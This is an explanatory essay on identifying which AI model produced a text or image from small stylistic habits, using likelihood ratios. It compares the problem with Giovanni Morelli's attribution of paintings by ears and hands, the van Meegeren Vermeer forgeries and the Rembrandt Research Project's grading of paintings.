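# Attributing AI outputs to their source models by small stylistic tells

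## What a tell is and what it can prove

Attributing AI output means trying to work out which AI model produced an unlabelled text or picture. Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have stylistic habits that nobody requested, such as frequent use of a particular adjective, a way of spacing dashes, or a stock surname for invented characters. Image generators have habits too. The question is whether such habits can show which model made an output of unknown origin. Art historians have long asked the same question about paintings, most famously the nineteenth-century Italian critic Giovanni Morelli, who attributed pictures by the way their painters drew ears and fingernails.

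A *tell* is a small habitual feature of an output that helps identify its maker, though the maker did not intend it as a signature. Watermarks and signed metadata also reveal an output's origin, but they are deliberate, so they are not tells. An output's *source model* is the model that produced it, and its *provenance* is where it came from.

Teachers and editors want such attributions when they suspect a student or author used a model, perhaps a forbidden one. Customers who buy access to a named model through a reseller want to check that they are getting that model. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 connections sold by three unofficial resellers, and 45.83% failed the identity check. AI labs look for their own model's habits in a rival model's output when they suspect the rival was trained on their model's outputs, which is called distillation.

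### Where the habits come from

A language model produces text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. At each step it uses the prompt and the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one, and adds it to the text. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) illustrates this with a sentence that begins "The sun". A hypothetical model gives "is" a probability of 0.40, "was" 0.25 and "also" 0.20. If it draws "also", the next token has a 0.88 probability of being "rises", because of Hemingway's novel *The Sun Also Rises*. If it draws "is", the probability of "rises" is only 0.001, and the most likely next token is "shining", at 0.45. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities at each step, so the continuation "also rises" has a probability of 0.20 × 0.88, or about 0.18.

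Because each step involves a random draw, the same prompt can produce a different text each time. A model's habit is therefore the rate at which it does something. For example, a model that favours the word "nuanced" uses it more often than other models do, but may still leave it out of most of its texts.

The probabilities come from training, which differs from lab to lab. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Each lab assembles its own collection, though these overlap heavily. The tokenizer, the fixed scheme that splits text into tokens, also varies. A rare name may be one token for one model and four for another, so the two models produce the same spelling through different sequences of predictions. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant, often by rewarding answers that human raters prefer, and much of a model's manner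 seems to come from this stage.

The best-documented case is vocabulary. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had two versions of a small Llama model from Meta, one from before post-training and one from after, continue thousands of biomedical abstracts. The frequency of "nuanced" rose from 0.6 occurrences per million words before post-training to 51.4 after. They then asked people to choose between abstracts with more and fewer such words, and people chose the ones with more 52.4% of the time. Training on many comparisons could turn this slight preference into a strong habit. The two Llama versions also differ in other ways, so the experiment does not show how much of the change comes from raters' taste.

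Post-training also narrows a model's range. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) followed two open model families through training and measured how surprising their short stories were, token by token, to a model from the other family. After post-training, the stories were 7.0 to 9.2% less surprising in one family and 24 to 25% less in the other. More predictable writing should be easier to recognise, and results from *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) suggest that it is. A classifier sorted the outputs of four post-trained models by source with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 87.3% for their base versions. However, the post-trained and base models received different kinds of prompt, which may explain part of the gap.

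Nearly all models share some habits. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) examines one of them, the emphatic self-correction ("it is not a phone, it is a companion"), and traces it to advertising copy and motivational posts in web text, probably amplified by preference training. Another cause it gives is that a model cannot take back a token once it is sampled, so its corrections stay on the page where a human writer would delete them. Because the habit is so common, it is fair evidence that a model wrote the text but poor evidence of which one.

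### Human or AI, which lab, which model

People often treat three questions as one: whether a human or an AI wrote a text, which lab's model wrote it, and exactly which model it was. The model family falls between the lab and the exact model. For example, a text may come from Anthropic (the lab), Claude Opus (the family) and Claude Opus 5.5 (the exact model).

*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) shows how much these questions differ in difficulty. Leading models were given a single text and asked about its origin, with no web access and no list of candidates. Telling human from AI writing is close to solved for unedited text. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written documents and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. For the other questions, 34 models from 11 labs generated stories, news articles and opinion pieces. The most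 accurate judge, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, named the right lab for 59.9% of these texts, the right family for 41.0% and the exact model for 10.7%.

Even the figure for labs averages two very different results. Fable 5.2 was right about 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and about 35.1% of those from the other eight labs. It did worst at identifying the exact model when that model was recent, and was right about only one of the 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. The strongest judges usually named an older model from the same lab. The tells they cited fit that pattern, since spaced dashes in Claude's news articles and Gemini's mixture of curly and straight quotation marks are habits of a lab's models in general. "Claude Opus 5.5 wrote this" is therefore a much stronger claim than "Claude wrote this", and evidence for the weaker claim may do little to support the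 stronger one.

### Choosing from a list

Desai and colleagues allowed any answer, which is unusual. Most studies test closed-set attribution, which means picking the source of a text from a fixed list of candidates. Open-set attribution allows for a source that isn't on the list. *Face-trace* (2026), a study of computer-generated faces, defines the difference formally. A closed-set classifier assigns every image to one of the generators in its training data. An open-set classifier also scores how poorly the image fits all of them, and returns "unknown" if the score passes a threshold.

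A classifier that can't answer "none of these" always names one of its candidates, because it scores each one and reports the highest scorer. It would attribute even one of Darwin's letters to a chatbot. A high score is little protection against this error, because the scores usually add up to one across the list. A score of 0.95 for Claude then means that the text looks far more like Claude than like the other candidates, but it may come from none of them. Similarly, the 97.1% accuracy that Sun and colleagues achieved with five well-known assistants applies only to texts that one of the five wrote.

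Attribution methods perform worse when the true source is missing from their training data. Shetty, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wrote the Book?*, had ten models write whole books, then withheld each model in turn from the training data. Existing methods lost as much as 70% of their performance on the withheld model, even with plenty of training books from the others. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) reports a better result for images. Its classifier was trained on 17 generators and then given images from 10 new ones, and its confidence scores separated new generators from known ones fairly well (0.875 on a combined measure where 1 is perfect). It did worst on modified versions of a generator in its training data, which it confidently attributed to that generator.

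New releases cause a similar difficulty for any list of text models. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a system on one older version from each of five model families. It named the family correctly for 99.72% of new texts from those versions and 84.30% of texts from later versions.

### Reading a text and questioning a model

Tells occur in ordinary output, which someone requested for another purpose. Anyone who can still prompt the suspected model can also question it and study the answers. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, repeatedly asks a model for trivial one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100, and treats the spread of answers as the model's fingerprint. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) likewise asks simple multiple-choice questions many times.

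The two situations call for separate standards of success. A customer checking a reseller can choose the questions and ask them a thousand times. A teacher holding an essay has the essay, on a topic that suited the assignment, possibly after the student has edited it. High accuracy in questioning a model says little about what the teacher can conclude. The vocabulary of the field does not help here: "active fingerprinting" means sending crafted questions in the paper by Zhang and colleagues, and implanting a mark in the model beforehand in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*

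### What one tell is worth

Forensic scientists measure the strength of evidence with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of finding the evidence if one source produced the item, divided by the probability of finding it if another did. The European network of forensic institutes, ENFSI (2024), prescribes it for evaluative reports in all forensic disciplines. In the United States, the working group on DNA analysis, SWGDAM (2025), tells laboratories to report the number itself. A ratio above 1 favours the first source, a ratio below 1 favours the second, and a ratio of 1 favours neither.

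An invented example shows how this works. Suppose a certain quirk appears in 10% of the texts that model A produces and in 0.1% of all other texts. Its likelihood ratio is 10 divided by 0.1, or 100. Suppose also that 5% of the texts in circulation come from A. Out of 10,000 texts, the expected numbers are:

| Source | Texts | With the quirk | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 500 | 50 | 450 |
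| All others | 9,500 | 9.5 | 9,490.5 |

Of the 59.5 texts with the quirk, 50 come from A, so finding the quirk raises the probability that A is the source from 5% to about 84%. Not finding it lowers the probability only to about 4.5%, because 450 of the 9,940.5 texts without the quirk are A's. The presence of a rare tell can therefore be much stronger evidence than its absence.

The 84% depends on A's 5% share of all texts as much as on the quirk. If A produced only 0.5% of the texts in circulation, the same quirk would raise its probability to about 33%, and the text would still more likely have come from another source. The 84% also depends on which sources make up the "others". If one of them is a sibling of A that also produces 5% of all texts and shows the quirk equally often, the probability of A falls to about 46%. The probability that the text came from one of the two siblings is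 about 92%, so the quirk is good evidence for the family but doesn't help tell the siblings apart.

In practice, someone has to estimate these percentages by counting the quirk in a large sample from model A and in a fair sample of everything else. The second count is harder, and it has to include models that few people have examined. Zhang and colleagues are right to treat a fingerprint match as support for an identity rather than proof.

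### Weak tells and longer texts

Most tells are much weaker than the invented quirk, but several together can be strong evidence. If tells occur independently, their likelihood ratios multiply. Ten tells with a ratio of 2 each have a combined ratio of 1,024, which raises a starting probability of 5% to 98%.

Tells are often not independent, though. A model that uses many headings probably uses many bullet points and much bold type as well, so counting all three at full value exaggerates the evidence. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) tested how well layout, grammar, word choice and meaning could separate two closely related Llama models. Each gave an accuracy of about 60% on its own, where guessing gives 50%, and all four together reached 66.4%.

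Longer texts help for the same reason, because every token is a small piece of evidence. If model A gives "also" a probability of 0.20 after "The sun" and model B gives it 0.05, the appearance of "also" carries a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of A. Multiplying such ratios along the text amounts to adding their logarithms. Radvand and colleagues work with the average, which they call log-perplexity:

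log-perplexity under A = −(1/N) × the sum, over all N tokens, of log(probability A gave to the token)

One test for a known list of candidates computes how surprising the text is under each model and picks the model with the lowest score. In a short text, a few chance word choices can put the wrong model ahead. As the text grows, these chance effects average out, while the typical difference between the models' probabilities remains.

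Radvand and colleagues prove that the chances of both kinds of error, naming a model that did not write the text and missing one that did, fall exponentially as the text gets longer. Roughly, if 100 tokens left a 10% chance of error, 200 would leave 1% and 300 would leave 0.1%. They also prove that for some pairs of models, no test's error can fall faster than exponentially. The proof assumes a minimum difference between the sources. When that difference is small, halving it requires about four times as much text for the same guarantee, and if two models had identical probabilities, no length would be enough. A longer list of candidates requires little extra text, because the amount grows only with the logarithm of the list's length.

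One test for the open-set question, whether model A or anything else wrote a text, compares the text's surprise under A with the surprise expected from A's own probabilities. A close match suggests that A wrote the text. The test works without knowledge of the other possible source, as long as that source differs enough from A.

In experiments with 300-token texts from four open models, the rate of false attributions never exceeded 2%. The test missed at most 4% of texts, except those from Llama 3. It missed 14% of Llama 3's news texts and 10% of its encyclopedic ones, with the related model Llama 2 among the alternatives. In a separate trial against human writing, accuracy usually leveled off at 30 to 150 tokens, and factual passages needed more tokens than stories.

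These results apply to a tester who can look up the probability of every token or estimate it by sampling the model repeatedly. A reader who notices dashes and adjectives uses a small part of that information. One striking token can also outweigh the rest of a page, so Ko and colleagues cap each token's contribution.

Modarres and colleagues tried to identify which model had written each answer from the text alone. After another model had paraphrased every answer, they removed the formatting and punctuation. With eight candidate models, accuracy was between 22 and 27% on 50 words and about 50% on the full answer, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Accuracy also depended on the kind of writing. On unaltered answers to a set of prompts not seen in training, the classifier identified the source of 95% of the arguments and pieces of advice, but only 36% of the texts in which the model had rewritten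 someone else's words.

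## Giovanni Morelli and the ears and hands of Italian painters

Giovanni Morelli (1816–1891) studied medicine and anatomy but never practised as a doctor. According to History Today's *The Birth of Giovanni Morelli*, he fought in the Italian Wars of Independence and sat in the first Italian parliament. He began publishing on art in his late fifties, with articles in a German-language journal between 1874 and 1876. He signed them as Ivan Lermolieff, an invented Russian scholar, and credited the German translation to Johannes Schwarze, also invented. His own name first appeared on an English edition in 1883.

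Morelli thought museums were full of pictures with the wrong painter's name on them, as Ginzburg recounts in *Morelli, Freud and Sherlock Holmes* (1980). Many old paintings are unsigned, and many are in poor condition or have been painted over, so it can be very hard to tell an original from a copy. In 1880 Morelli proposed 56 changes of attribution for the Dresden gallery alone. He rejected all five of the gallery's attributions to Giorgione, the Venetian painter he admired most.

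Morelli complained that earlier critics had judged authorship only by the general impression a picture made and by written documents. Two critics can have different impressions of the same picture, and an old inventory entry for "a sleeping Venus" may fit several paintings. He wanted evidence in the picture itself that anyone could check.

### From secure pictures to doubtful ones

The method starts with pictures whose author is not in doubt. For Giorgione, Morelli named three: an altarpiece in Castelfranco, *The Tempest* and *The Three Philosophers*. This first step relied partly on documents. In *The “New” Giorgione*, a doctoral thesis on the painter's Victorian critics, Uglow (2011) points out that Morelli accepted the last two because Marcantonio Michiel, a Venetian who made notes on private collections in the early sixteenth century, had listed them.

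The connoisseur next records how the painter draws the same small features from one secure picture to another, and how his contemporaries draw them. Morelli published drawings of typical ears and hands, and an 1890 volume of his studies, Lermolieff's *Kunstkritische Studien über italienische Malerei*, has 62 illustrations. His descriptions of ears, which Uglow quotes, are brief:

| Painter | Typical ear, according to Morelli |
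|---|---|
| Giovanni Bellini | Round and fleshy |
| Mantegna | Longer and very cartilaginous |
| Palma Vecchio | Large and rounded, with a pointed, well-defined lobe |
| Cariani | Rounded, with no distinct lobe |
| Bonifazio | Long |

Morelli used other features in the same way. Botticelli painted square fingernails with black outlines. Titian made the ball of a man's thumb too large, and Morelli listed fifty works that show this.

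The last step is to look for these forms in the doubtful picture. Suppose a gallery attributes a Venetian portrait to Palma, but the sitter's ear has no distinct lobe. That counts against Palma and in favour of Cariani, and the connoisseur would then compare the hands. The comparison also helps with a damaged picture, because a restorer may have repainted the face but not the ear.

According to Morelli, the method worked only for painters with a manner of their own, since imitators had no forms that were theirs. He thought it worked best for the fifteenth and early sixteenth centuries. He argued that painters of that period showed more of the bones and muscles under the flesh, which made their hands easier to tell apart, and also that Italian painters lost their individuality soon after Raphael died in 1520.

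### Why trivial details should be revealing

The most famous features of a painter's work are the worst evidence of who painted a picture, because copyists try hardest to reproduce them. Ginzburg's examples are the upturned eyes of Perugino's central figures and the smile of Leonardo's women. Copyists pay less attention to earlobes, and so does the original painter, who has drawn hundreds of them and no longer thinks about how to draw them.

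Morelli wrote that most people have "favourite words and sayings, which they often employ involuntarily", and that almost every painter has similar peculiarities without knowing it. A language model's overuse of "nuanced" fits this comparison rather well, although the model's habit comes from training rather than inattention.

Bernard Berenson (1865–1959), Morelli's most successful follower, turned Morelli's reasoning into four tests in his 1894 essay "Rudiments of Connoisseurship". A detail is useful for attribution if it expresses nothing, does not attract attention, is not dictated by fashion, and leaves the painter free to form a habit. An earlobe does well on all four. A mouth does badly on the first because its shape changes with the sitter's mood, and a sleeve does badly on the third. Berenson also ranked the parts of a picture by how much they reveal about who painted it.

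These tests are stricter than Morelli's own practice. His list of Giorgione's characteristic details has five entries: long oval faces on the women, eyes set close together, a hand with the first finger extended, fantastic costumes, and a poetic landscape with tall trees. The pointing finger is expressive, and Uglow notes that Renaissance painters used it constantly to tell a story. Costume follows fashion, and the landscape is probably the first thing an imitator would copy. Morelli never described Giorgione's ear, although ears are clearly visible in seven of the fourteen pictures he originally attributed to the painter. He also took the list from two panels in the Uffizi, which were not among his three secure works.

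Another weakness is that a detail can be habitual without being distinctive. The fifty thumbs by Titian are good evidence that he often drew them that way. Calculating a likelihood ratio also requires knowing how often other Venetians did, and Morelli's descriptions are often too loose to settle that. He described the ears painted by Titian, Palma and Cariani as round, and he described both Giorgione's women and the Madonnas of the Milanese painter Boltraffio as having a "long oval" face.

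The reasoning also holds only if nobody copies the ears. A forger who had read Morelli might well copy them, and a workshop assistant could learn to paint ears the way the master did.

### The Sleeping Venus

In his most famous attribution, Morelli announced in 1880 that a painting in Dresden of a naked Venus asleep in a landscape was an original by Giorgione. The gallery had labelled it as the work of Sassoferrato, a seventeenth-century painter, supposedly copying a lost Titian. Joseph Crowe and Giovanni Battista Cavalcaselle, the leading authorities on Italian painting at the time, had accepted the label.

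He gave his visual evidence in a footnote. He pointed to the red-brown cloth with its gold border, the pinched pleats of the white cloth, and a streak of light on the houses in the background, which reminded him of *The Tempest*. He wrote that Giorgione's thumbs were very different from Titian's, but he did not say how. He compared the oval face with those in the Castelfranco altarpiece and in a Madonna in Madrid.

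The written evidence was stronger. Michiel had recorded a painting by Giorgione of a naked Venus sleeping in a landscape, in the Marcello family's house in Venice. In 1648 the biographer Carlo Ridolfi described a sleeping Venus in the same house, with a Cupid at her feet holding a little bird. The Dresden picture has no visible Cupid because, according to the gallery's catalogue, the figure had been so badly damaged that someone painted over it. The catalogue also recorded that the picture had come to Dresden as a Titian. Together, the three sources connect the painting in Dresden with the one in Venice.

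Morelli insisted that he had recognised Giorgione's hand before learning of Michiel's note. That may be true, but in the 1891 edition he cut the footnote on visual details and kept the documents. Uglow concludes that the documents secured the attribution, along with Morelli's praise of the picture as a perfect expression of Giorgione's personality.

By 1891 Morelli could report that the gallery's director and most European critics agreed with him. Scholars now generally hold that Giorgione began the *Venus* and Titian finished it, though they disagree about how much each painted. Michiel's note already suggested that Titian had worked on the landscape as well as the Cupid. When Morelli quoted Ridolfi, he inserted a comment that limited Titian's part to the Cupid.

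This division of the work weakens the footnote's argument. The houses that Morelli thought typical of Giorgione are almost identical to a group of buildings in several Titians, including his *Noli me tangere*. Uglow also sees one kind of light on the body and another on the cloth, which suggests that two painters worked on the picture. The Prado, which owns the Madrid Madonna, now attributes it to Titian, so half of Morelli's comparison for the face may have been with a work by the wrong painter. Morelli was largely right about the *Venus*, but several of the details he cited point at least as much to Titian.

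### How many of his attributions lasted

Morelli also reattributed the *Concert*, a painting of three musicians in the Pitti Palace in Florence, from Giorgione to the young Titian. He based his argument on the shape of the hands and ear, the figures' gestures, and the unreliability of the merchant behind the old attribution. Uglow finds the argument convincing and counts the *Concert* with the *Venus* as Morelli's two most successful attributions.

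Several of his other Giorgiones have since gone to other painters:

| Picture | Morelli's grounds | Attribution Uglow reports |
|---|---|---|
| *Madonna and Child with Saints*, Madrid | He saw Giorgione's "hand and the feeling" at once | Titian |
| *Nymph and Satyr* | Low forehead, arrangement of the hair, close-set eyes, tapering fingers | Dosso Dossi |
| *Portrait of a Lady*, Borghese Gallery, Rome | Yearning eyes, low forehead, refined mouth, and a sudden recognition | Licinio |

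The *Nymph and Satyr* is the most instructive of these because Morelli did cite four details there. The attribution to Giorgione was older than his book, but he thought the details supported it. They were probably common among the painters around Giorgione. Morelli himself named nine who worked in Giorgione's manner and said there were many others. If a dozen painters shared the four details, finding them in the picture is only weak evidence that Giorgione painted it.

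Morelli's attribution of the *Portrait of a Lady* went wrong in another way. He first thought of Dosso Dossi, then of Sebastiano del Piombo, and rejected both before settling on Giorgione. Licinio, whom scholars now prefer, was not among the candidates he described considering. Open-set attribution is difficult for the same reason, since ruling out some candidates does not establish another when the true source may not be on the list.

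Counts of his overall record are more favourable. Karl Woermann, who became director of the Dresden gallery in 1882, accepted 46 of Morelli's 56 changes there, or 82%. Jaynie Anderson, Morelli's biographer, maintains that more than 80% of his attributions are still valid. Letteratura artistica (2019), an art-literature blog, compares her figure with a claim by the art historian Mina Gregori that a much larger share of Cavalcaselle's attributions has lasted. Its reviewer finds both claims naive because nobody can verify them.

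The objection is fair. Attributions that scholars accept may still be wrong, and the scholars who judge them mostly rely on their own trained eyes. Woermann was also a sympathetic reader, and Morelli praised his new catalogue as logical and scientific. More importantly for the method, a count of correct attributions includes those that rested mainly on documents, as that of the *Venus* did. The count can therefore show that Morelli was a good connoisseur, but not that he succeeded by studying ears and hands.

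### Bode's attack and Wollheim's defence

Morelli's most prominent enemy was Wilhelm von Bode of the Berlin museums, who described the spread of Morelli's ideas as an epidemic of "Lermolieffmania". Bode and other critics of the time presented the method as a crude mechanical trick that would let any gallery visitor reattribute the pictures. Bode also complained in 1891 that Morelli wrote in "the crudest manner" and made fun of Germans on nearly every page.

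The quarrel was partly personal. Morelli mocked German professors, and he had earlier stopped Bode from buying *The Tempest* for Berlin by arranging a sale that kept it in Venice. Still, the charge of crudeness has some basis in what Morelli wrote. He called the typical forms of hand and ear "indisputable and practical facts, accessible to every observer", which sounds like a recipe anyone could follow. But elsewhere he described his method as only an aid to identifying a painter. In an 1889 letter he admitted exaggerating the forms in his diagrams so that the public could see them.

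The philosopher Richard Wollheim defended the more modest version in a 1973 essay on the origins of scientific connoisseurship. He concluded that the method is "a means of correcting or refining judgement" (quoted by Uglow). On this view, a connoisseur can still form an opinion by looking at the whole picture, then use the details to catch mistakes. That answers Bode's charge, since only someone with trained judgement can use a check on it. Berenson used the method in a similar way in 1926. He first established a picture's period and school, and turned to Morelli's procedure only to identify the individual painter.

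### Ginzburg's detectives and doctors

The Italian historian Carlo Ginzburg was more interested in how Morelli reasoned than in whether he was right. He compares Morelli with Sigmund Freud, who drew conclusions about the mind from slips and symptoms, and with Arthur Conan Doyle's detective Sherlock Holmes. All three use details that others ignore to infer something they cannot observe directly. Ginzburg traces the likeness to medicine, in which Morelli, Freud and Conan Doyle had all trained. Doctors infer a disease they cannot see from its signs. He finds a much older form of the same reasoning in hunters, who worked out from tracks and droppings what animal had passed.

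In a 1914 essay on Michelangelo's *Moses*, Freud recalled learning about Morelli, under the pseudonym Lermolieff, long before he had heard of psychoanalysis, and called Morelli's method closely related to his own. He also owned one of Morelli's books, with a note recording that he got it in Milan.

Ginzburg's example from Sherlock Holmes is "The Cardboard Box", an 1892 story in which an elderly woman receives two severed ears in the post. Holmes notices that one of them matches her own ear in every important respect, and infers that the victim was a close blood relation. Similarly, many tells in AI outputs can identify only the family a model belongs to, not the specific model.

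Ginzburg argues that the conclusions of doctors, historians and connoisseurs always involve some guesswork, because they have to explain single cases, while physics since Galileo has dealt with what can be measured and repeated. This explains well why Morelli could not offer proof, but it is not evidence that his guesses were reliable. Ginzburg's comparison with Sherlock Holmes is not evidence either, since Holmes is always right only because Conan Doyle arranged the facts.

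### Details or a general impression

Ginzburg accepts Morelli's claim that he studied the details before naming the painter, but others doubt it. The art historian Carol Gibson-Wood cited the Borghese *Portrait of a Lady* as a vivid example of Morelli not using his own method. By his own account, Morelli stood entranced before the picture until the answer suddenly came to him. He cried out Giorgione's name and imagined the picture agreeing, and he listed the eyes, forehead and mouth only afterwards.

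Morelli followed the same order in a private letter. In January 1881 his friend Jean Paul Richter sent him a photograph of a print after a painting of *Judith*. Morelli replied that it had immediately given him the impression of a genuine Giorgione, then mentioned the oval of the face, the left leg and the pinched folds of the drapery. In his book he cautiously endorsed the attribution but gave no details.

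Morelli sometimes trusted his overall impression over the details. He rejected one supposed Botticelli because its hands looked lifeless to him, even though they had Botticelli's typical form. He could not see Giorgione in the workmanship of a portrait of a young man in Budapest, and in 1880 he left it off his list of Giorgione's certain works. By 1891 he had decided that its conception and spirit pointed to Giorgione after all. Wollheim proposed that the details served to correct Morelli's judgement, but they did not do so in these two cases.

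Some evidence suggests that Morelli did use the method he published. Anderson found that he was already recording painters' fat hands and sharply drawn mouths in his notebooks from the early 1860s, more than a decade before his first article. His treatment of the Florentine painter Bacchiacca also follows the published method much more closely than his treatment of Giorgione does. Uglow thinks details and impression are a false choice, because Morelli believed that a painter's spirit showed in the forms he drew and that a connoisseur needed both. Uglow also warns against reading the books too literally, since Morelli set out the method in a fictional conversation between Lermolieff and an old Italian, and was often ironic. Berenson gave a similar warning in 1901, telling readers not to be "foolish enough to take him at his word".

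For Giorgione, at least, Morelli seems usually to have formed his impression before he listed the details. The attributions may still be right, since an experienced connoisseur may respond to an ear before he can explain what is odd about it, but the details are weaker evidence for them. Any two Venetian paintings of the period have something in common, and a connoisseur who already believes that Giorgione painted both will find it. The details would be stronger evidence if Morelli had chosen them beforehand from securely attributed paintings and asked someone who did not know his opinion to look for them.

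## Where connoisseurs erred: false Vermeers and Rembrandt's workshop

If a connoisseur is wrong about who painted a reference picture, later comparisons with it can mislead even when every detail matches. This happened after experts accepted a forgery as the work of the Dutch painter Johannes Vermeer (1632–1675), who left only about 35 known pictures. Rembrandt's (1606–1669) work was hard to attribute because his pupils learned to paint as he did and used the same materials.

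### The *Supper at Emmaus*

In 1937 a lawyer who claimed to represent a Dutch family estate showed Abraham Bredius a large painting of Christ at supper with his disciples. Bredius, then in his eighties, was a former director of the Mauritshuis museum in The Hague and had a good record of identifying Vermeers. ArtBabble's *Van Meegeren's Fake Vermeers* recounts that in 1889 he recognised Vermeer's *Allegory of Faith* at an auction where it was on sale under another painter's name. He certified the new picture as a Vermeer and announced it in *The Burlington Magazine*, a leading art journal, as perhaps the painter's masterpiece.

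Its painter was Han van Meegeren (1889–1947), a Dutch artist who resented the critics for ignoring his own work. According to the website Essential Vermeer, he spent four years learning to make new paint look old. Oil paint normally takes about fifty years to harden fully, so he mixed his pigments with Bakelite, a synthetic resin, and baked the canvas. He used the canvas of a real seventeenth-century painting, removing most of the picture with pumice and water but keeping its network of cracks.

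Bredius noticed the signature and the *pointillés*, small dots of light paint, on the bread, but wrote that he needed neither to be convinced. He was moved by the picture's apparently untouched condition and, above all, by a depth of religious feeling he had found in no other Vermeer. He called it "quite different from all his other paintings and yet every inch a Vermeer".

The difference should have worried him, but it fit his existing theory that Italian painting had influenced Vermeer. Van Meegeren had based the composition on one by Caravaggio, hoping for this reaction. The subject also protected Van Meegeren because experts had few similar paintings to compare with an early religious Vermeer in an Italian manner, whereas they could have compared a forged interior with the real ones in museums.

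The dealer D. A. Hoogendijk, who believed the picture was genuine, handled the sale. The Boymans museum in Rotterdam bought it for between 520,000 and 550,000 guilders and unveiled it in June 1938. Bredius contributed some of the money.

### How each forgery helped the next

Once the *Emmaus* was in a museum, it became one of the pictures that people consulted to learn what a Vermeer looked like. The art historian A. B. de Vries included it in his 1939 catalogue of the painter's work. Van Meegeren sold five more biblical "Vermeers" over the next few years, mostly at much higher prices:

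| Forgery | Buyer | Price in guilders |
|---|---|---|
| *Supper at Emmaus* | Boymans museum | 520,000–550,000 |
| *Head of Christ* | D. G. van Beuningen, collector | 400,000–475,000 |
| *Last Supper* | D. G. van Beuningen | 1,600,000 |
| *Blessing of Jacob* | W. van der Vorm, shipowner | 1,270,000 |
| *Christ with the Adulteress* | Hermann Göring | 1,650,000, paid in paintings |
| *Washing of the Feet* | Dutch state | 1,250,000–1,300,000 |

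The forgeries changed the standard for judging a Vermeer. Suppose, for illustration, that a certain heavy eyelid appears in none of the 35 genuine Vermeers and in all six forgeries. Before 1937, the eyelid would have been a reason to reject a picture. After experts accept the *Emmaus*, one of the 36 accepted Vermeers has it. After they accept all six forgeries, six of 41 have it (about 15%), including most of the biblical pictures. A seventh forgery with the same eyelid would then look like a typical religious Vermeer, although the eyelid is van Meegeren's habit.

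In one case, van Meegeren deliberately sold the *Head of Christ* before claiming to have found the *Last Supper*, for which the head was supposedly a study. Van Beuningen, who owned the study, was eager to have the full picture. Van Meegeren copied the head of Saint John in the *Last Supper* from Vermeer's *Girl with a Pearl Earring*, so part of the forgery did match a genuine work.

The accepted list of Vermeer's paintings was unreliable even before the *Emmaus*. In 1935 the Boymans museum exhibited fifteen pictures under his name, and six were not his.

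### The confession and the laboratory

Van Meegeren's own confession, not a connoisseur, exposed the forgeries. In May 1945 an Allied officer found *Christ with the Adulteress* in Göring's collection, and investigators traced the sale to van Meegeren. The Dutch authorities arrested him for collaborating with the enemy, which could carry the death penalty. After about two weeks in prison he said he had painted the picture himself, along with the *Emmaus* and several others.

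Van Meegeren had an obvious motive to claim that he had painted the *Emmaus*. To prove it, he painted another "Vermeer", *Jesus among the Doctors*, under guard. This showed that he could paint in the same manner, but not that he had painted the *Emmaus*. *A Corpus of Rembrandt Paintings IV* (Van de Wetering, 2005) reports that a state institute in Brussels confirmed his claim through laboratory tests.

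A material that did not exist in Vermeer's lifetime rules him out as the painter, however good the picture looks. Bakelite, for example, was invented in the twentieth century. A later analysis, described in CODART's *New facts on forged Vermeer painting*, also found pigments in the *Emmaus* that came into use only after Vermeer's time, though people had believed for decades that van Meegeren used only seventeenth-century pigments. In November 1947 a court sentenced van Meegeren to a year in prison for forgery, and he died the next month.

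De Vries reacted by removing every work he doubted. His 1948 edition listed 35 Vermeers, down from 43 according to Essential Vermeer, or 45 by another count. At least one of the pictures he removed was probably genuine.

### Grading the Rembrandts

The scandal also influenced the Rembrandt Research Project, the largest attempt to separate Rembrandt's own paintings from the rest. Bob Haak, who instigated the project, had begun his career in 1950 as an assistant to Hoogendijk, the dealer who sold the *Emmaus*. In 1956 Haak was hanging a Rembrandt exhibition at the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam. *On Rembrandtness* (Schwartz, 2016) recounts how Haak looked at the paintings leaning against the wall and thought that one man could not have made them all. He and several colleagues founded the project in 1968.

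Members travelled in pairs to examine the paintings in person, then graded each one A if they accepted it as Rembrandt's, C if they rejected it, and B if they could do neither. About 5% of the entries received a B. The first three volumes of their catalogue, published between 1982 and 1989, cover 1625 to 1642 and contain 146 paintings graded A.

At the start the team expected to find many forgeries and later imitations. Josua Bruyn, its first chairman, said in 1969 that these accounted for many more false Rembrandts than the work of pupils did. Tree-ring dating, which shows roughly when the tree used for an oak panel was growing, proved him wrong. No panel came from a tree felled much later than the supposed date of the painting. The team had long taken a bust of an old man in The Hague for a later imitation, but its panel came from the same plank as the panels of two early Rembrandts, in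 Hamburg and Berlin.

A shared plank is strong evidence that two pictures come from the same workshop, but almost no evidence of who in the workshop painted them, because a pupil could take a panel from the same stack. The likelihood ratio strongly favours Rembrandt over a later forger, but is close to 1 between Rembrandt and a pupil.

The team therefore went back to judging by style and tried to give explicit reasons for each verdict. It identified features shared by a group of accepted paintings from one short period, then looked for them in paintings from the next. If a picture departed from the pattern, the team no longer attributed it to Rembrandt unless it could explain the difference, for example because the picture was a sketch. Van de Wetering, who had joined the team as an assistant, later identified three assumptions behind this procedure: that Rembrandt's style varied only within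 limits, that it developed gradually, and that he usually worked on a picture alone. In the team's account, none of the 146 A paintings contains a passage by one of Rembrandt's assistants.

The members sometimes trusted the pattern over historical evidence. The printmaker J. C. van Vliet made prints of two of the paintings soon after they were painted, with inscriptions naming Rembrandt as the inventor. Most of the team still rejected both paintings. After repeated arguments, they moved one, a laughing man in a metal collar, to B as a compromise. Van de Wetering published a minority opinion on the other, a head of an old man.

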